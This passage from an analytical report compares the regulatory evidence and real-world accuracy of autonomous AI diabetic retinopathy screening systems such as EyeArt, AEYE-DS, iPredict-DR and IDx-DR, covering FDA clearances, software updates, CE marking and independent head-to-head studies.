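Eyenuk tested EyeArt at seven primary care and four ophthalmology sites. AOP's *FDA approves AI technology for diabetic retinopathy screening* (2020) gives a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 88% for more-than-mild DR. Ipp and colleagues published the trial in 2021 and reported a sensitivity of 95.5%, according to Retinal Physician. Eyenuk later reanalysed 655 of the participants and reported a sensitivity of 94.4% (168 of 178 eyes) and a specificity of 86.3% (922 of 1,068 eyes) for the original version (FDA summary, 2023).

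EyeArt's specificity of 86.3% is per eye, whereas IDx-DR's 89.5% is per person. Specificity is lower per person than per eye, so a buyer who compares the two figures directly will underestimate the difference in referrals. EyeArt's specificity per person is between about 74%, if errors in the two eyes were independent, and 86%, if they always occurred together.

EyeArt also reports vision-threatening DR separately, which could help a clinic decide whom to refer urgently. In the reanalysis, the original version flagged 125 eyes as having vision-threatening disease, including 38 of the 41 that had it. Fewer than one in three of these flags were correct, mainly because the condition is rare among people without an earlier diagnosis.

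To add the Topcon NW400 in 2023, Eyenuk ran a new prospective study at six sites that had contributed no training data. Staff photographed the same people with the new camera and a Canon, and the Wisconsin reading centre graded separate widefield photographs. This is a good design for isolating the effect of a camera because the patients and their disease are the same for both cameras.

| EyeArt v2.2.0, more-than-mild DR, per eye | Canon | Topcon NW400 |
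|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95.9% (70 of 73) | 94.4% (68 of 72) |
| 95% confidence interval | 90.4% to 100% | 88.3% to 98.8% |
| Specificity | 86.4% (216 of 250) | 91.1% (226 of 248) |
| 95% confidence interval | 81.2% to 91.1% | 86.8% to 94.8% |

Sensitivity was similar with the two cameras, but the Canon photographs produced 34 false alarms and the Topcon photographs 22. Different cameras could cause a gap like this by shifting the software's scores, but the sample is too small to tell. The sample was also narrow, since 147 of the 171 people in the accuracy analysis were White and one was Asian.

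The update also narrowed which patients the label covers. The 2020 clearance covered adults with no earlier diagnosis of *more than mild* retinopathy, whereas the 2023 clearance covers only adults with no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy at all. The new label therefore excludes people with known mild disease, so a clinic that installs the new version should check which of its patients it may still screen.

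### AEYE-DS: one photograph per eye

AEYE Health's system can work from a single photograph of each eye, centred on the macula. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, August 2026) reports three prospective studies that the company ran, AEYE-1 to AEYE-3. Many of the paper's authors work for AEYE Health, which has not made the data public.

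The studies closely follow the IDx-DR design. They used novice operators, permitted six attempts, and had readers at an independent reading centre grade widefield photographs and OCT scans.

| | AEYE-1 | AEYE-2 | AEYE-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Topcon NW400, tabletop | Optomed Aurora, handheld | Optomed Aurora, handheld |
| Participants | 531 at eight sites, 2020 to 2021 | 317 of the people in AEYE-1 | 365 screened at five sites, 2023 |
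| People with disease whom the software flagged | 53 of 57 | 34 of 37 (inferred) | about 37 of 40 (inferred) |
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 93% (83% to 97%) | 92% (79% to 97%) | 93% (80% to 97%) |
| Specificity (95% interval) | 91% (88% to 94%) | 94% (90% to 96%) | 89% (85% to 92%) |
| Lower limit above the 82% sensitivity goal? | Yes | No | No |
| Lower limit above the 87% specificity goal? | Yes | Yes | No |

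The inferred counts are those that fit the published percentages and intervals. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues say all three studies exceeded the goals of 82% and 87%, and the central estimates did. But AEYE-1 used a stricter test, which required the lower confidence limit to exceed the goal, and only AEYE-1 passed that test on both measures. The handheld estimates may well be right, but each handheld study had only about 40 people with the disease, so the results are also compatible with a true sensitivity of 80%. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA Clears AI Device for Portable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, AEYE Health called these two studies "large-scale" when it announced the handheld clearance, which was the first for autonomous AI with a handheld camera.

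About 890 different people took part, although the paper's title refers to over 1,200 patients. The 1,210 total adds 531, 317 and 362, which counts the AEYE-2 participants twice.

The summary in Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* (2022) confirms that in AEYE-1 the software flagged 53 of 57 people with disease and cleared 370 of 405 without it. The analysis therefore covers 462 of the 531 people enrolled. The reported imageability of 99.14% fits 462 results from 466 people, so poor photographs explain only four of the 69 missing people. The other 65 are missing for other reasons, probably including reference images that the readers could not grade.

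Those 65 could change the sensitivity estimate because the study had so few cases. At the trial's prevalence of 12.3%, about eight of them would have had disease. If the software had missed five of those eight, sensitivity would fall from 93% to 86%. AEYE Health gives no worst-case calculation like the one IDx supplied.

AEYE Health also tested its software on two photographs per eye, the same input that IDx-DR uses. With the extra photographs, the software found one more of the 57 people with disease but produced 11 more false alarms among the 405 without it. Specificity was 88.6%, but its lower limit of 85.2% fell short of the 87% goal. The company argued that the higher sensitivity justified a few more unnecessary referrals, and the FDA cleared both the one-photograph and two-photograph versions. A clinic with few specialist appointments has good reason to prefer the one-photograph version.

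In AEYE-3, sensitivity was 93% when the readers identified disease from photographs alone and 90% (77% to 96%) when they also used OCT to identify macular edema. The FDA's summary (2024) includes the second figure, but Dvey-Aharon and colleagues report only the first. The difference is about one person, and both intervals are wide. All three studies reported that the software flagged everyone at ETDRS level 43 or above, the same pattern as in the IDx-DR trial.

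### Why the AEYE-DS figures do not show that it beats its rivals

Dvey-Aharon and colleagues compare the 93% sensitivity they found for AEYE-DS with about 86% to 87% for IDx-DR on the same model of camera, and with 81% in a trial of another handheld system, the RetinaVue 700. They call AEYE-DS "next-generation" because of such differences. But no patient in these comparisons had a result from both systems.

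AEYE-DS detected 53 of the 57 people it was meant to detect (93%), and IDx-DR detected 173 of 198 (87%). Chance alone could account for this difference, because its 95% interval runs from roughly 5 percentage points in favour of IDx-DR to 12 in favour of AEYE-DS.

The IDx trial sought out people with poorly controlled diabetes, and 24% of those analysed had disease, whereas AEYE-1 enrolled people as they came and 12% had it. The mix of severity affects sensitivity more than prevalence does, because nearly all of the cases that IDx-DR missed were at level 35. The same software would have a higher sensitivity in a trial with a smaller share of its cases at that level.

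Retinal Physician recommends testing systems on the same images, because differences in population, reference standard and photography make comparisons between studies unreliable. AEYE Health has better grounds for claiming convenience. Its software needs half as many photographs as IDx-DR, and about 12% of AEYE-1 participants needed dilating drops, compared with 23.6% of those who received a result in the IDx-DR trial.

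### iPredict-DR: the newest system

The FDA cleared iPredict-DR to "automatically detect more than mild diabetic retinopathy" in adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Fierce Biotech wrongly reported that the system detects mild disease, which could lead a clinic to assume that a patient with a negative result has a healthy retina.

iHealthScreen describes the software at one point as "computer-aided detection", a phrase that often means software that assists a human reader. The rest of the FDA record shows that it is autonomous in the sense that matters for a clinic. A healthcare assistant with at most half an hour of self-training can operate it, and it returns a result and a referral recommendation without anyone interpreting the photographs. When the photographs are too poor, it recommends a referral.

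In iHealthScreen's pivotal trial, the software found 184 of 215 people with disease, a sensitivity of 85.6% (80.3% to 89.7%). It correctly gave a negative result to 602 of 656 people without disease, a specificity of 91.8% (89.4% to 93.6%). The sensitivity estimate was the lowest among the four systems' main trials, but the companies counted people differently. When the reading centre could not grade someone's reference images but the software had given a positive or negative result, iHealthScreen counted that person as having disease. IDx left such people out of its main analysis, so its sensitivity of 87.4% is not comparable with iHealthScreen's 85.6%, even before considering differences between the patients.

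The summary also contains two loose ends that a careful buyer could ask the company about:

- Its definitions place ETDRS level 20 in both the healthy and the diseased group. The second mention is probably a mistake for level 35, the usual threshold.
- It reports that 8 of the 871 people had images of insufficient quality, yet the accuracy figures include all 871. The company must have counted those eight as positive or negative, and the choice affects the results slightly.

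iPredict-DR's results appear less consistent across repeated photographs than those in the earlier systems' studies. Results for the same eye agreed 94.7% of the time when one operator photographed it twice and 91% of the time when different operators did. The company's target was only 80%. IDx reported 99.6% agreement, but it measured whole patients rather than single eyes and used a different sample, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Clinics using iPredict-DR can still expect some results to change when staff repeat the photographs.

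### How the FDA clears a software update

Digital Diagnostics has changed IDx-DR twice through the 510(k) route. The 2021 update mainly altered the program that operators see, adding step-by-step guidance and feedback on image quality. The company submitted software tests and a usability study but no new accuracy data, according to Innolitics.

The 2022 update, version 2.3, replaced the quality algorithm, which can affect accuracy because it determines which patients get a result. According to the summary in Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* (2022), Digital Diagnostics ran the new version on stored photographs from the 2017 pivotal trial, without recruiting new participants, and compared the results with the original reference gradings. Of the trial's participants, 850 had usable images and a reference grading.

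| Same 850 people | Original version | Version 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Received a result from their first photographs | 533 (62.7%) | 552 (64.9%) |
| Received a result from their final photographs | 819 (96.4%) | 809 (95.2%) |
| Sensitivity | 87.37% (173 of 198) | 87.69% (171 of 195) |
| Specificity | 89.53% (556 of 621) | 90.07% (553 of 614) |
| Sensitivity if every missing result is an error | 85.22% | 84.24% |
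| Specificity if every missing result is an error | 85.94% | 85.47% |

Both accuracy figures rose slightly, but the new version gave ten fewer people a result. When missing results count as errors, it was slightly less accurate than the old one. These differences are tiny, so the update appears to have left accuracy on these photographs about the same.

Because the patients, photographs and gradings are identical, any difference between the two columns must come from the software. A new trial would need far more people to detect an equally small change, because its patients would differ from those in the first trial.

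The re-run used only photographs from the original ten clinics, taken with one model of camera by operators trained for the trial. It therefore could not show how version 2.3 would perform at new sites, for example on darker or blurrier photographs. The clearance applied the 2017 evidence to a new version without adding any sites or patients.

A re-run also cannot fully reproduce a clinic visit. During the trial, the original quality algorithm prompted operators to take another photograph or use dilating drops. Version 2.3 would have prompted retakes at different moments, and nobody can know what those photographs would have looked like. Using one test set repeatedly carries a further risk, because a company that knows how its software performed on those images may favour changes that suit them, even without training on them.

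In 2023, Eyenuk tested its new quality algorithm by re-running the stored images from its pivotal study. The algorithm raised the share of eyes with a result from 97.3% to 99.1%, with little change in accuracy. Eyenuk needed new photographs to test the new camera, because the stored images all came from Canon cameras.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes significant future updates in its original submission. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new submission for each one. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for such plans in 2022. The FDA finalised its guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

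Under the guidance, a plan should describe the specific changes, set out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The device must keep its intended use. A plan for a retinal screening system could, for example, let a manufacturer replace its image-quality algorithm if the new version met fixed limits for sensitivity, specificity and missing results on images its developers had never seen. If those images came only from the original trial, the plan would have the same weakness as the IDx-DR re-run.

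No retinopathy system is known to have an authorised predetermined change control plan. The FDA's database lists "No" for iPredict-DR (FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026)), AEYE-DS (FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2022)), and both EyeArt's first version (FDA (2020)) and its update (FDA (2023)), although the first version predates the 2022 law. IDx supplied a change protocol under the special controls, but that protocol identifies changes that need a new submission, whereas an authorised plan covers changes that don't.

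### CE marking in Europe

A manufacturer needs a CE mark to sell a medical device in the European Union. Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, determines the risk class of software. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration.

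Retinopathy screening is hard to classify under this rule. A missed case can lead to permanent blindness, which points towards class III, but the disease usually progresses slowly and patients return for further screening. Manufacturers have generally placed screening software in class IIa or IIb.

For all three classes, a notified body must assess the manufacturer's quality system and technical documentation. Notified bodies are independent organisations, mostly private companies, that national authorities designate and manufacturers pay. The manufacturer must also prepare a clinical evaluation, which can combine its own studies with published literature and, under strict conditions, data on an equivalent device. Europe has no counterpart to the FDA's special controls that sets out the clinical data retinal software needs.

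Carl Zeiss Meditec's VISUHEALTH-AI and Google's ARDA (Automated Retinal Disease Assessment) are CE-marked but are not among the FDA's retinopathy clearances. They therefore have no 510(k) summary in which a buyer could check how many people had the disease, the exclusions or the cameras, so the buyer has to rely on published studies and the manufacturer's documents. The date of the CE mark also matters, because the older directive was generally less demanding than the current regulation. ARDA first received a mark by 2019, when the directive was still in force.

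CE-marked systems can also perform very differently from one another. Retinal Physician describes a London evaluation of eight such systems in which the false-positive rate among people with no retinopathy ranged from 4.3% to 61.4%.

Great Britain accepts devices with either a CE mark or its own UKCA mark, but software that can be sold there is not automatically used in national screening programmes. The UK National Screening Committee advises separately on whether those programmes should adopt it. Work done for the committee found that most commercial systems lack evidence it would need, namely comparisons of accuracy in diverse populations and prospective studies of the software in use.

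## Accuracy in clinics the software has not seen

Most of the studies behind the US clearances tested one company's software on patients whom that company had arranged to enrol. Independent researchers have since run several finished products on the same photographs from a health service's archive, so the products can be compared fairly. The largest such study, in London, was published in 2025. An earlier one, at two US veterans' hospitals, had much worse results, partly because the researchers defined a positive case differently.

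### Eight systems on the same London photographs

Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025), in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, invited 25 manufacturers to submit software that had a CE mark or was about to get one. Eight took part. The researchers ran the eight systems on photographs from 201,438 visits by 126,365 people to the North East London screening programme. These were all the visits in 2021 and 2022 that had complete human grades. South Asian people made 39% of the visits, White people 32% and Black people 17%.

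Staff had dilated the patients' pupils and photographed the optic disc and macula of each eye, using a range of approved cameras. The software ran on a secure server, and the manufacturers had no access to the human grades. The NHS and two charities paid for the study.

The reference standard was the programme's final human grade for the worse eye. Under the English rules, referable disease means pre-proliferative retinopathy (R2), proliferative retinopathy (R3) or diabetic damage at the macula (M1). The researchers counted a software result as positive if the system found signs of retinopathy, could not assess the images or failed to run, because a person would then have to look at the photographs.

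| System | Referable disease flagged | Proliferative disease flagged | No retinopathy, but flagged | All visits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 99.5% | 61.4% | 73.5% |
| Eyecheckup AI | 95.8% | 97.5% | 50.6% | 64.9% |
| DRISTi 2.0 | 87.2% | 98.7% | 38.9% | 49.8% |
| EyeArt v3.0.0 | 98.2% | 99.4% | 26.4% | 48.5% |
| OphtAI 2.3 | 89.8% | 95.8% | 13.2% | 34.1% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 97.7% | 18.2% | 32.7% |
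| Remidio | 87.0% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 28.3% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 96.8% | 4.3% | 22.8% |

The eight systems performed similarly on proliferative disease but very differently on healthy eyes. They also differed on referable disease as a whole, mostly because of cases with only mild retinopathy but some damage at the macula. These made up about three-quarters of the referable cases (18,620 of 24,479), and the systems flagged between 79.5% and 98.3% of them.

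### Why a sensitive system can still swamp a clinic

Proliferative disease accounted for 1% of the London visits, and 65% of visits showed no retinopathy. Advanced disease usually leaves many obvious lesions, so it tends to score above almost any operating threshold. The number of false alarms depends on how many healthy retinas score above the same threshold, which sensitivity does not measure.

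NEC's system missed about 10 of the 1,978 proliferative cases and flagged about 81,000 visits at which the patient had no retinopathy. MONA missed about 63 proliferative cases and flagged fewer than 6,000 such visits. NEC's system therefore found about 53 more proliferative cases but raised about 75,000 more false alarms. It also found about 3,500 more referable cases, nearly all of them macular damage in eyes with mild retinopathy. Whether the extra detections justify the extra false alarms depends on who has to deal with the false alarms.

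The choice of threshold explains only part of the spread. DRISTi and Remidio detected almost the same share of referable disease, but DRISTi flagged more than four times as many people without retinopathy. EyeArt detected more referable disease than Eyecheckup AI and flagged about half as many people without retinopathy. In each pair, one product was better at distinguishing referable disease from healthy eyes on these photographs.

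Six of the eight systems had a second approved threshold, designed to detect more severe disease. At that threshold they raised fewer false alarms but missed more referable disease, although some still detected nearly all R2 and R3 cases. The figures in the table apply only to the first threshold, so a buyer should ask which one the manufacturer will install.

### How the software compared with human graders

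Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that all eight systems did "as well as or better than primary human graders" at detecting R2 and R3 disease. Primary graders, who read each set of photographs first, classified 95.8% of the proliferative cases as referable, the same share as the weakest system.

That comparison favours the software, because a system counted as correct if it flagged any retinopathy, but a primary grader only if they called the disease referable. In the English programme, a second grader checks every visit at which the primary grader sees any retinopathy, so a case that the primary grader underrates can still be caught. Primary graders saw some retinopathy in 98.4% of proliferative cases and 99.4% of R2 cases. Only three of the eight systems beat the first figure, and three beat the second. EyeArt and NEC's system beat both.

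The study's reference standard also favours the human graders, because a second grader checks only 10% of the visits in which the primary grader sees no retinopathy. Any disease the primary grader misses in the other 90% counts as "no retinopathy". A system that correctly flags it gets a false positive, and the grader's mistake isn't counted. The researchers think few proliferative cases were missed this way.

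The English programme requires its human graders to have a sensitivity above 85% for referable disease and a specificity above 80%. At the thresholds in the table, only Remidio's system met both standards, with 87.0% sensitivity and 80.9% specificity. MONA and Retmarker fell just short on sensitivity, and the other five met the sensitivity standard but not the specificity standard. The specificity standard is meant to limit unnecessary hospital referrals, so it matters less for software whose positive results go to a human grader.

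### Differences between groups of patients

The study was large enough to measure precisely how well the systems detected proliferative disease in each of the three main ethnic groups. For R2 and R3 disease, each system's sensitivity usually varied by less than 2 percentage points between groups defined by ethnicity, sex or deprivation. The gaps between age groups were larger, up to 7 points.

Results varied more between patient groups for referable disease as a whole than for severe disease. DRISTi flagged 91.0% of referable cases in White patients and 83.9% in Black patients, and Retmarker flagged 87.6% and 80.3%. MONA flagged 90.2% of referable cases in people under 30 and 76.2% in those aged 75 or over. The researchers' conclusion that performance was equitable is therefore much better supported for severe disease than for the milder cases that make up most referrals.

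False alarm rates varied even more, and the gap between White and Black patients differed in direction between the two products. Among people without referable disease, DRISTi flagged 54.4% of visits by White patients and 37.8% of visits by Black patients, while EyeArt flagged 35.8% of visits by White patients and 48.1% of visits by Black patients. The White patients were older on average, which may explain part of DRISTi's gap, since it raised far more false alarms in older people. EyeArt also flagged the oldest patients most often, so age cannot explain why it flagged Black patients more. A clinic therefore cannot assume that a pattern in one product will appear in another.

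Human graders also did worse with older patients. In two London programmes over about eight years, primary graders recognised 99.4% of active proliferative cases as referable in people under 30, but 91.7% in people aged 75 or over. Cataracts and small pupils probably make their photographs harder for both people and software to read.

### Why the London results do not transfer directly to autonomous use

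The London study tested software for triage, where even the system with the most false alarms reduces the graders' work. Retinal Physician applies the results to the 2.2 million people England screens each year and estimates that the most selective system would remove about 1.7 million visits from their queue, and the least selective about 572,000.

If the same software worked alone, every flagged patient would need a specialist appointment. The table shows the effect for three of the systems, assuming the London mix of patients.

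| Per 1,000 visits | NEC | EyeArt v3.0.0 | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients sent to a specialist | 735 | 485 | 228 |
| Of these, patients with referable disease | 120 | 119 | 102 |
| Patients with referable disease sent home | 2 | 2 | 19 |

NEC's system would send nearly three-quarters of patients to a specialist, which removes most of the benefit of screening. MONA's would refer a manageable share, but it would miss about one in six people with referable disease. Most of the people it missed had macular damage with otherwise mild retinopathy, which the programme usually follows with more photographs rather than urgent treatment. Among the 18,887 referable cases in people with good eyesight, each system missed between 5 and 24 that the programme had referred urgently for retinopathy.

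Testing eyesight can catch some of the disease the software misses. Also counting everyone with vision of 6/12 or worse as positive raised the lowest sensitivity for referable disease from about 84% to 87%, but it raised the share of visits flagged by the most selective system from 23% to 35%. An autonomous system that receives only photographs cannot apply this rule unless the clinic also tests vision.

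In the final grading, human graders judged the photographs from about 5,600 of the visits ungradable. The published percentages imply that EyeArt flagged about 96% of these visits, but MONA flagged only just over a third and cleared the rest. Some of these patients may have had disease hidden by a cataract. A clinic with no human grader would depend on the software to detect unreadable photographs.

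The clinical setting differs too. Trained screening staff took the London photographs through dilated pupils, while in US primary care, novice operators often photograph undilated eyes for autonomous systems. The London sample also included people whose retinopathy was already known from earlier screening, a group the US labels generally exclude. Graders scored the same kind of flat photographs that the software read, so the London sensitivities are weak evidence of how well the software detects macular swelling visible only on an OCT scan.

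### Seven systems at two veterans' hospitals

The earlier comparison, *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021), used 311,604 images from 23,724 US veterans screened in Seattle or Atlanta between 2006 and 2018. The researchers invited 23 companies, and five supplied seven systems in return for anonymity. Each company sent its locked software on a computer that had no internet connection during the test.

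Against the hospitals' original grades, sensitivity ranged from 50.98% to 85.90% and specificity from 60.42% to 83.69%. These figures caused concern because all seven systems either had regulatory approval or were already in clinical use somewhere. They were also worse than the results the companies had reported from their own tests, according to *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices* (Cleland, Tufail and colleagues, 2025).

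To check the original grades, three ophthalmologists independently regraded 735 visits without seeing the earlier grades, and a retina specialist settled their disagreements. The researchers chose some of these visits to include more severe disease. On this sample, the hospitals' own graders had a sensitivity of 82.22% and a specificity of 84.36%. Only system G was not significantly worse than the graders on either measure. Systems E and F were more sensitive (92.71%) but less specific.

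The human graders missed no one with moderate disease or worse whose photographs were readable, and systems E, F and G did about as well. System A flagged only 74.42% of proliferative cases, which is consistent with 32 of 43. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 85%, and even 85% would be dangerously low for a system working alone.

### Why the two studies differ

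The main sensitivity figures in the two studies are based on different definitions of a positive case. In London, a positive case was referable disease under the English rules, while at the veterans' hospitals it was any retinopathy, even a single microaneurysm, or an ungradable set of photographs.

If every London visit with any retinopathy counted as a positive case, the range of sensitivities would fall from 84–99% to about 59–97%, and its lower end would be close to that of the veterans' study. This suggests that a large part of the apparent gap between the studies comes from how they define a positive case. The comparison is imperfect, because a manufacturer that knew its software had to detect any retinopathy might have chosen a different threshold.

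Ungradable photographs account for more of it. Visits with such photographs made up 3,861 of the 8,465 visits counted as positive in the veterans' study, or 46%. For those visits, the sensitivity figures measured whether the software and the human grader agreed that a photograph was unreadable. If the software read a photograph that the grader could not and correctly reported no disease, the result would be counted as a miss and lower its sensitivity. The main analysis in the London study excluded such visits.

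Dilation affects how many photographs are unreadable. In Atlanta, where technicians dilated every patient's pupils, 2.47% of visits were ungradable, compared with 16.23% in Seattle, where dilation was not routine. The systems also generally performed better on the Atlanta images. However, the Atlanta technicians were trained extensively and retook poor photographs, so dilation may not fully explain these differences.

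Lee and colleagues partly attribute the different predictive values at the two hospitals to the prevalence of retinopathy, which they give as 14.79% in Atlanta and 29.95% in Seattle. Those percentages include ungradable visits. Diagnosed retinopathy appeared in 12.3% of all visits in Atlanta and 13.7% in Seattle. Seattle's reported prevalence was higher mainly because it had many more photographs that nobody could grade.

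The veterans' images also differed more from the software's usual input. A visit produced about nine photographs on average, including views of the peripheral retina and the outside of the eye, and some systems may have used more of these images than others. The companies could ask about the image protocol beforehand and adjust their software to it. The London images were the two standard views of each eye that many commercial systems are designed for.

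The age of the software may also matter, but its effect cannot be measured from these studies. The makers of EyeArt, OphtAI and Retmarker took part in both, but the first study did not name its systems, so their older and newer versions cannot be compared. The weakest systems in the first study probably did perform worse than the weakest in London, even after allowing for differences in definitions. System A missed about a quarter of the proliferative cases in the regraded sample, whereas no system in London missed more than about 4%. Either the products had improved or the makers of weak ones stayed out of a study that would publish their names.

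### EyeArt in five different settings

EyeArt has accuracy figures from more settings than most of its rivals, so it is a useful example of how much one product's results can vary. The 2019 figures come from *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System* (Bhaskaranand, Ramachandra and colleagues), and the Oslo figures come from *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI* (Karabeg, Petrovski and colleagues, 2025). The Oslo paper also quotes the results of the 2021 study, which Heydon and colleagues ran prospectively at three English screening centres.

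| Setting | Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Counted per |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100,000 consecutive visits, 2019 | v2.0 | 91.3% | 91.1% | Visit |
| US pivotal trial, 655 people reanalysed | v2.1.0 | 94.4% | 86.3% | Eye |
| English programme, about 30,000 people, 2021 | not given | 95.7% | 54.0% | Person |
| Oslo, 128 people, 2025 | v2.1.0 | 89.7% | 83.0% | Eye |
| North East London, 201,438 visits, 2025 | v3.0.0 | 98.2% | 60.2% | Visit |

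Sensitivity varies by about 9 points, but specificity ranges from 54% to 91%. The low English specificity is partly due to the shift in grading rules described earlier. In North East London, EyeArt flagged 84.5% of visits by people with mild retinopathy and a healthy macula, whom the English programme does not refer even at ETDRS level 35. Among people with no retinopathy, its specificity was 73.6%, close to the bottom of the 74% to 86% per-person range implied by the US figures.

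The 2019 figures may overstate the software's accuracy. Lee and colleagues list the 2019 study among those that excluded ungradable images or patients with other eye diseases, which can raise measured accuracy.

The Oslo study is too small to estimate sensitivity precisely. Only 29 of its 247 eyes had referable disease, and EyeArt flagged 26 of them. Karabeg and colleagues report a 95% interval for sensitivity of 85.9% to 93.4%, which appears to be calculated from all 247 eyes. Calculated from the 29 eyes with referable disease, the interval is about 74% to 96%. None of the participants had proliferative disease, the most advanced stage, so the study doesn't show how well EyeArt detects it.

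The Oslo reference standard was also fairly weak. An ophthalmologist, an optometrist and nurses agreed on a grade together from flat photographs. EyeArt found some retinopathy in 101 eyes and the human team in 50, although the paper reverses these two numbers in places. The researchers suggest that the extra positives arose partly because EyeArt had not been validated for one of their two cameras. One author works for Eyenuk.

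### What the pooled studies add

A meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues (2025) in *npj Digital Medicine* pooled results for regulator-approved systems. According to Retinal Physician, it covers 82 studies, 25 devices and 887,244 examinations in 28 countries. Retinal Physician interprets the pooled estimates as a sign that the systems' diagnostic performance is robust overall, but still recommends testing in the target population. In *Real-World Prospective Validation and Economic Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, Ran, Ding and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from prospective studies. They found few studies from low-income countries and few that reported macular edema or several levels of severity.

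These reviews show that systems from more than one company have performed well in more than one country, but they are much less useful for choosing a product. In North East London, every system was tested on the same patients and photographs against the same reference standard, yet the false-positive rate among people without retinopathy ranged from 4.3% to 61.4%. The systems' average rate was about 28%, and only EyeArt's was within 5 points of it. Pooling studies from different countries also combines different cameras, definitions of disease and ways of handling ungradable images.

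A pooled estimate also reflects the weaknesses of the studies that go into it. Karabeg and colleagues cite systematic reviews that found variable performance, low specificity, poor methods and a high risk of bias in research on this kind of software. Products without published data cannot contribute to the estimate. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, by Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, looked for published evidence on 36 AI devices for eye images approved in Europe, Australia or the United States. Moorfields Eye Hospital's *Study flags evidence gaps in AI eye imaging devices* reports that 19% of them had no peer-reviewed data on accuracy or outcomes.

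### How unfamiliar the clinics really were

Both head-to-head studies state that none of the systems had trained on the images used to test them, so the software could not have done well by recognising photographs it had already learned from. But a company may have trained its software on photographs from a neighbouring programme with the same cameras, the same protocol and a similar population, so conditions at the test clinics may not have been new to it.

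Some of the London systems had links to English screening. EyeArt can report results on the English grading scale, and the 2021 study had tested it at three English centres. NEC supplies the software that the North East London programme uses to manage its screening records. London may therefore have been a more familiar setting for these two products than a new clinic elsewhere would be, though neither link shows that a system had an unfair advantage. Rudnicka and colleagues acknowledge that the eight systems may have been developed on populations similar to the one in the study, which could have improved their results.

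Buyers often lack the information to judge whether a product will be accurate in their own clinics. Moorfields Eye Hospital reports that approved eye-imaging products came with too little information about their training data, including the patients' age, gender and ethnicity. A clinic can ask the manufacturer which countries, cameras and screening programmes supplied the training images. If the answer is vague, the clinic has little basis for judging whether a good result in London will hold for its own patients.

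### Which versions and companies the studies covered

Both head-to-head studies tested commercial products, and research models can fail far more badly in a new place. In *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 2,930 public images and then ran it unchanged on a different public collection. Its sensitivity for referable disease fell from 92.7% to 35.0%, while its specificity rose from 93.9% to 96.6%.

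That pattern suggests that the scores had shifted downwards and many diseased eyes no longer reached the threshold. The AUC also fell, from 0.984 to 0.795, so the model was worse at ranking diseased eyes above healthy ones. Choosing new thresholds using local grades recovered only part of the lost agreement with human graders. None of the commercial systems in London performed nearly as badly, so results like these are a poor guide to approved products. But they do show that high accuracy on a developer's own test images is weak evidence of accuracy elsewhere.

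Researchers sometimes test a version of commercial software that regulators have not cleared for a particular market. All eight London systems had a CE mark for class II devices or were waiting for one, according to the study's *Supplementary appendix* (2025). The version of EyeArt tested there, v3.0.0, is newer than the two that the FDA has cleared, v2.1.0 and v2.2.0. One of the seven systems in the veterans' study had FDA clearance. It must have come from Eyenuk, the only participating company with a clearance at the time, but the systems are identified only by letter, so readers cannot tell which results are Eyenuk's. The Oslo researchers used v2.1.0 with cameras that its US label does not cover.

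Many companies declined to take part. Of those invited, 17 of 25 did not complete the London study and 18 of 23 did not complete the veterans' study. The reasons companies gave for withdrawing from the London study included doubt that their software would perform well on its images. The published results may therefore be better than those of the market as a whole. Cleland, Tufail and colleagues want such studies to publish the list of invited companies and to admit only those that agree to be named. Several of these researchers also worked on the London study, which followed this approach.

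The absences matter most to US buyers, because only one of the four manufacturers with FDA clearances for retinopathy screening, Eyenuk, took part in either comparison. Digital Diagnostics was invited to both, AEYE Health to the veterans' study and iHealthScreen to the London study. A US primary care clinic therefore cannot use either study to learn how LumineticsCore, AEYE-DS or iPredict-DR compare with their rivals on the same patients.

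## Accuracy with unfamiliar cameras, and images the software cannot read

A clinic that buys screening software often already owns a retinal camera, or wants one that is cheaper or more portable than the camera listed on the software's label. With a different camera, the software may reject more photographs, leaving more people without a result, or it may accept the photographs and get more results wrong. Staff notice rejected photographs on the first day, but wrong results are much harder to notice because they look the same as correct ones.

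### How a camera changes the photograph

Most screening cameras capture 40 to 50 degrees of the retina at a time. Neither software nor a human grader can find disease outside the photographed area. The field of view also affects how large a lesion appears in the image. One degree covers about 0.3 mm of retina, so a 45-degree photograph spans about 13 mm. If the photograph is 1,000 pixels wide, a microaneurysm 0.05 mm across is about four pixels across in the image. Many neural networks shrink the photograph before analysing it, and if they halve its width, the microaneurysm is only about two pixels across.

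Blur from poor focus, cheap optics or an unsteady hand hides the smallest lesions first. Colour matters because microaneurysms and haemorrhages are dark red spots on an orange-red background, and manufacturers process colour and contrast differently. File compression discards fine detail and can leave specks that resemble tiny lesions. A narrow pupil lets in less light and can leave part of the photograph in shadow. Pupils are narrower in bright rooms and in older people.

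When a clinic replaces a tabletop camera with a handheld one, the optics, the field of view, the number of photographs and the operator's skill often all change at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused a change in accuracy.

### Why accuracy can fall while the AUC stays the same

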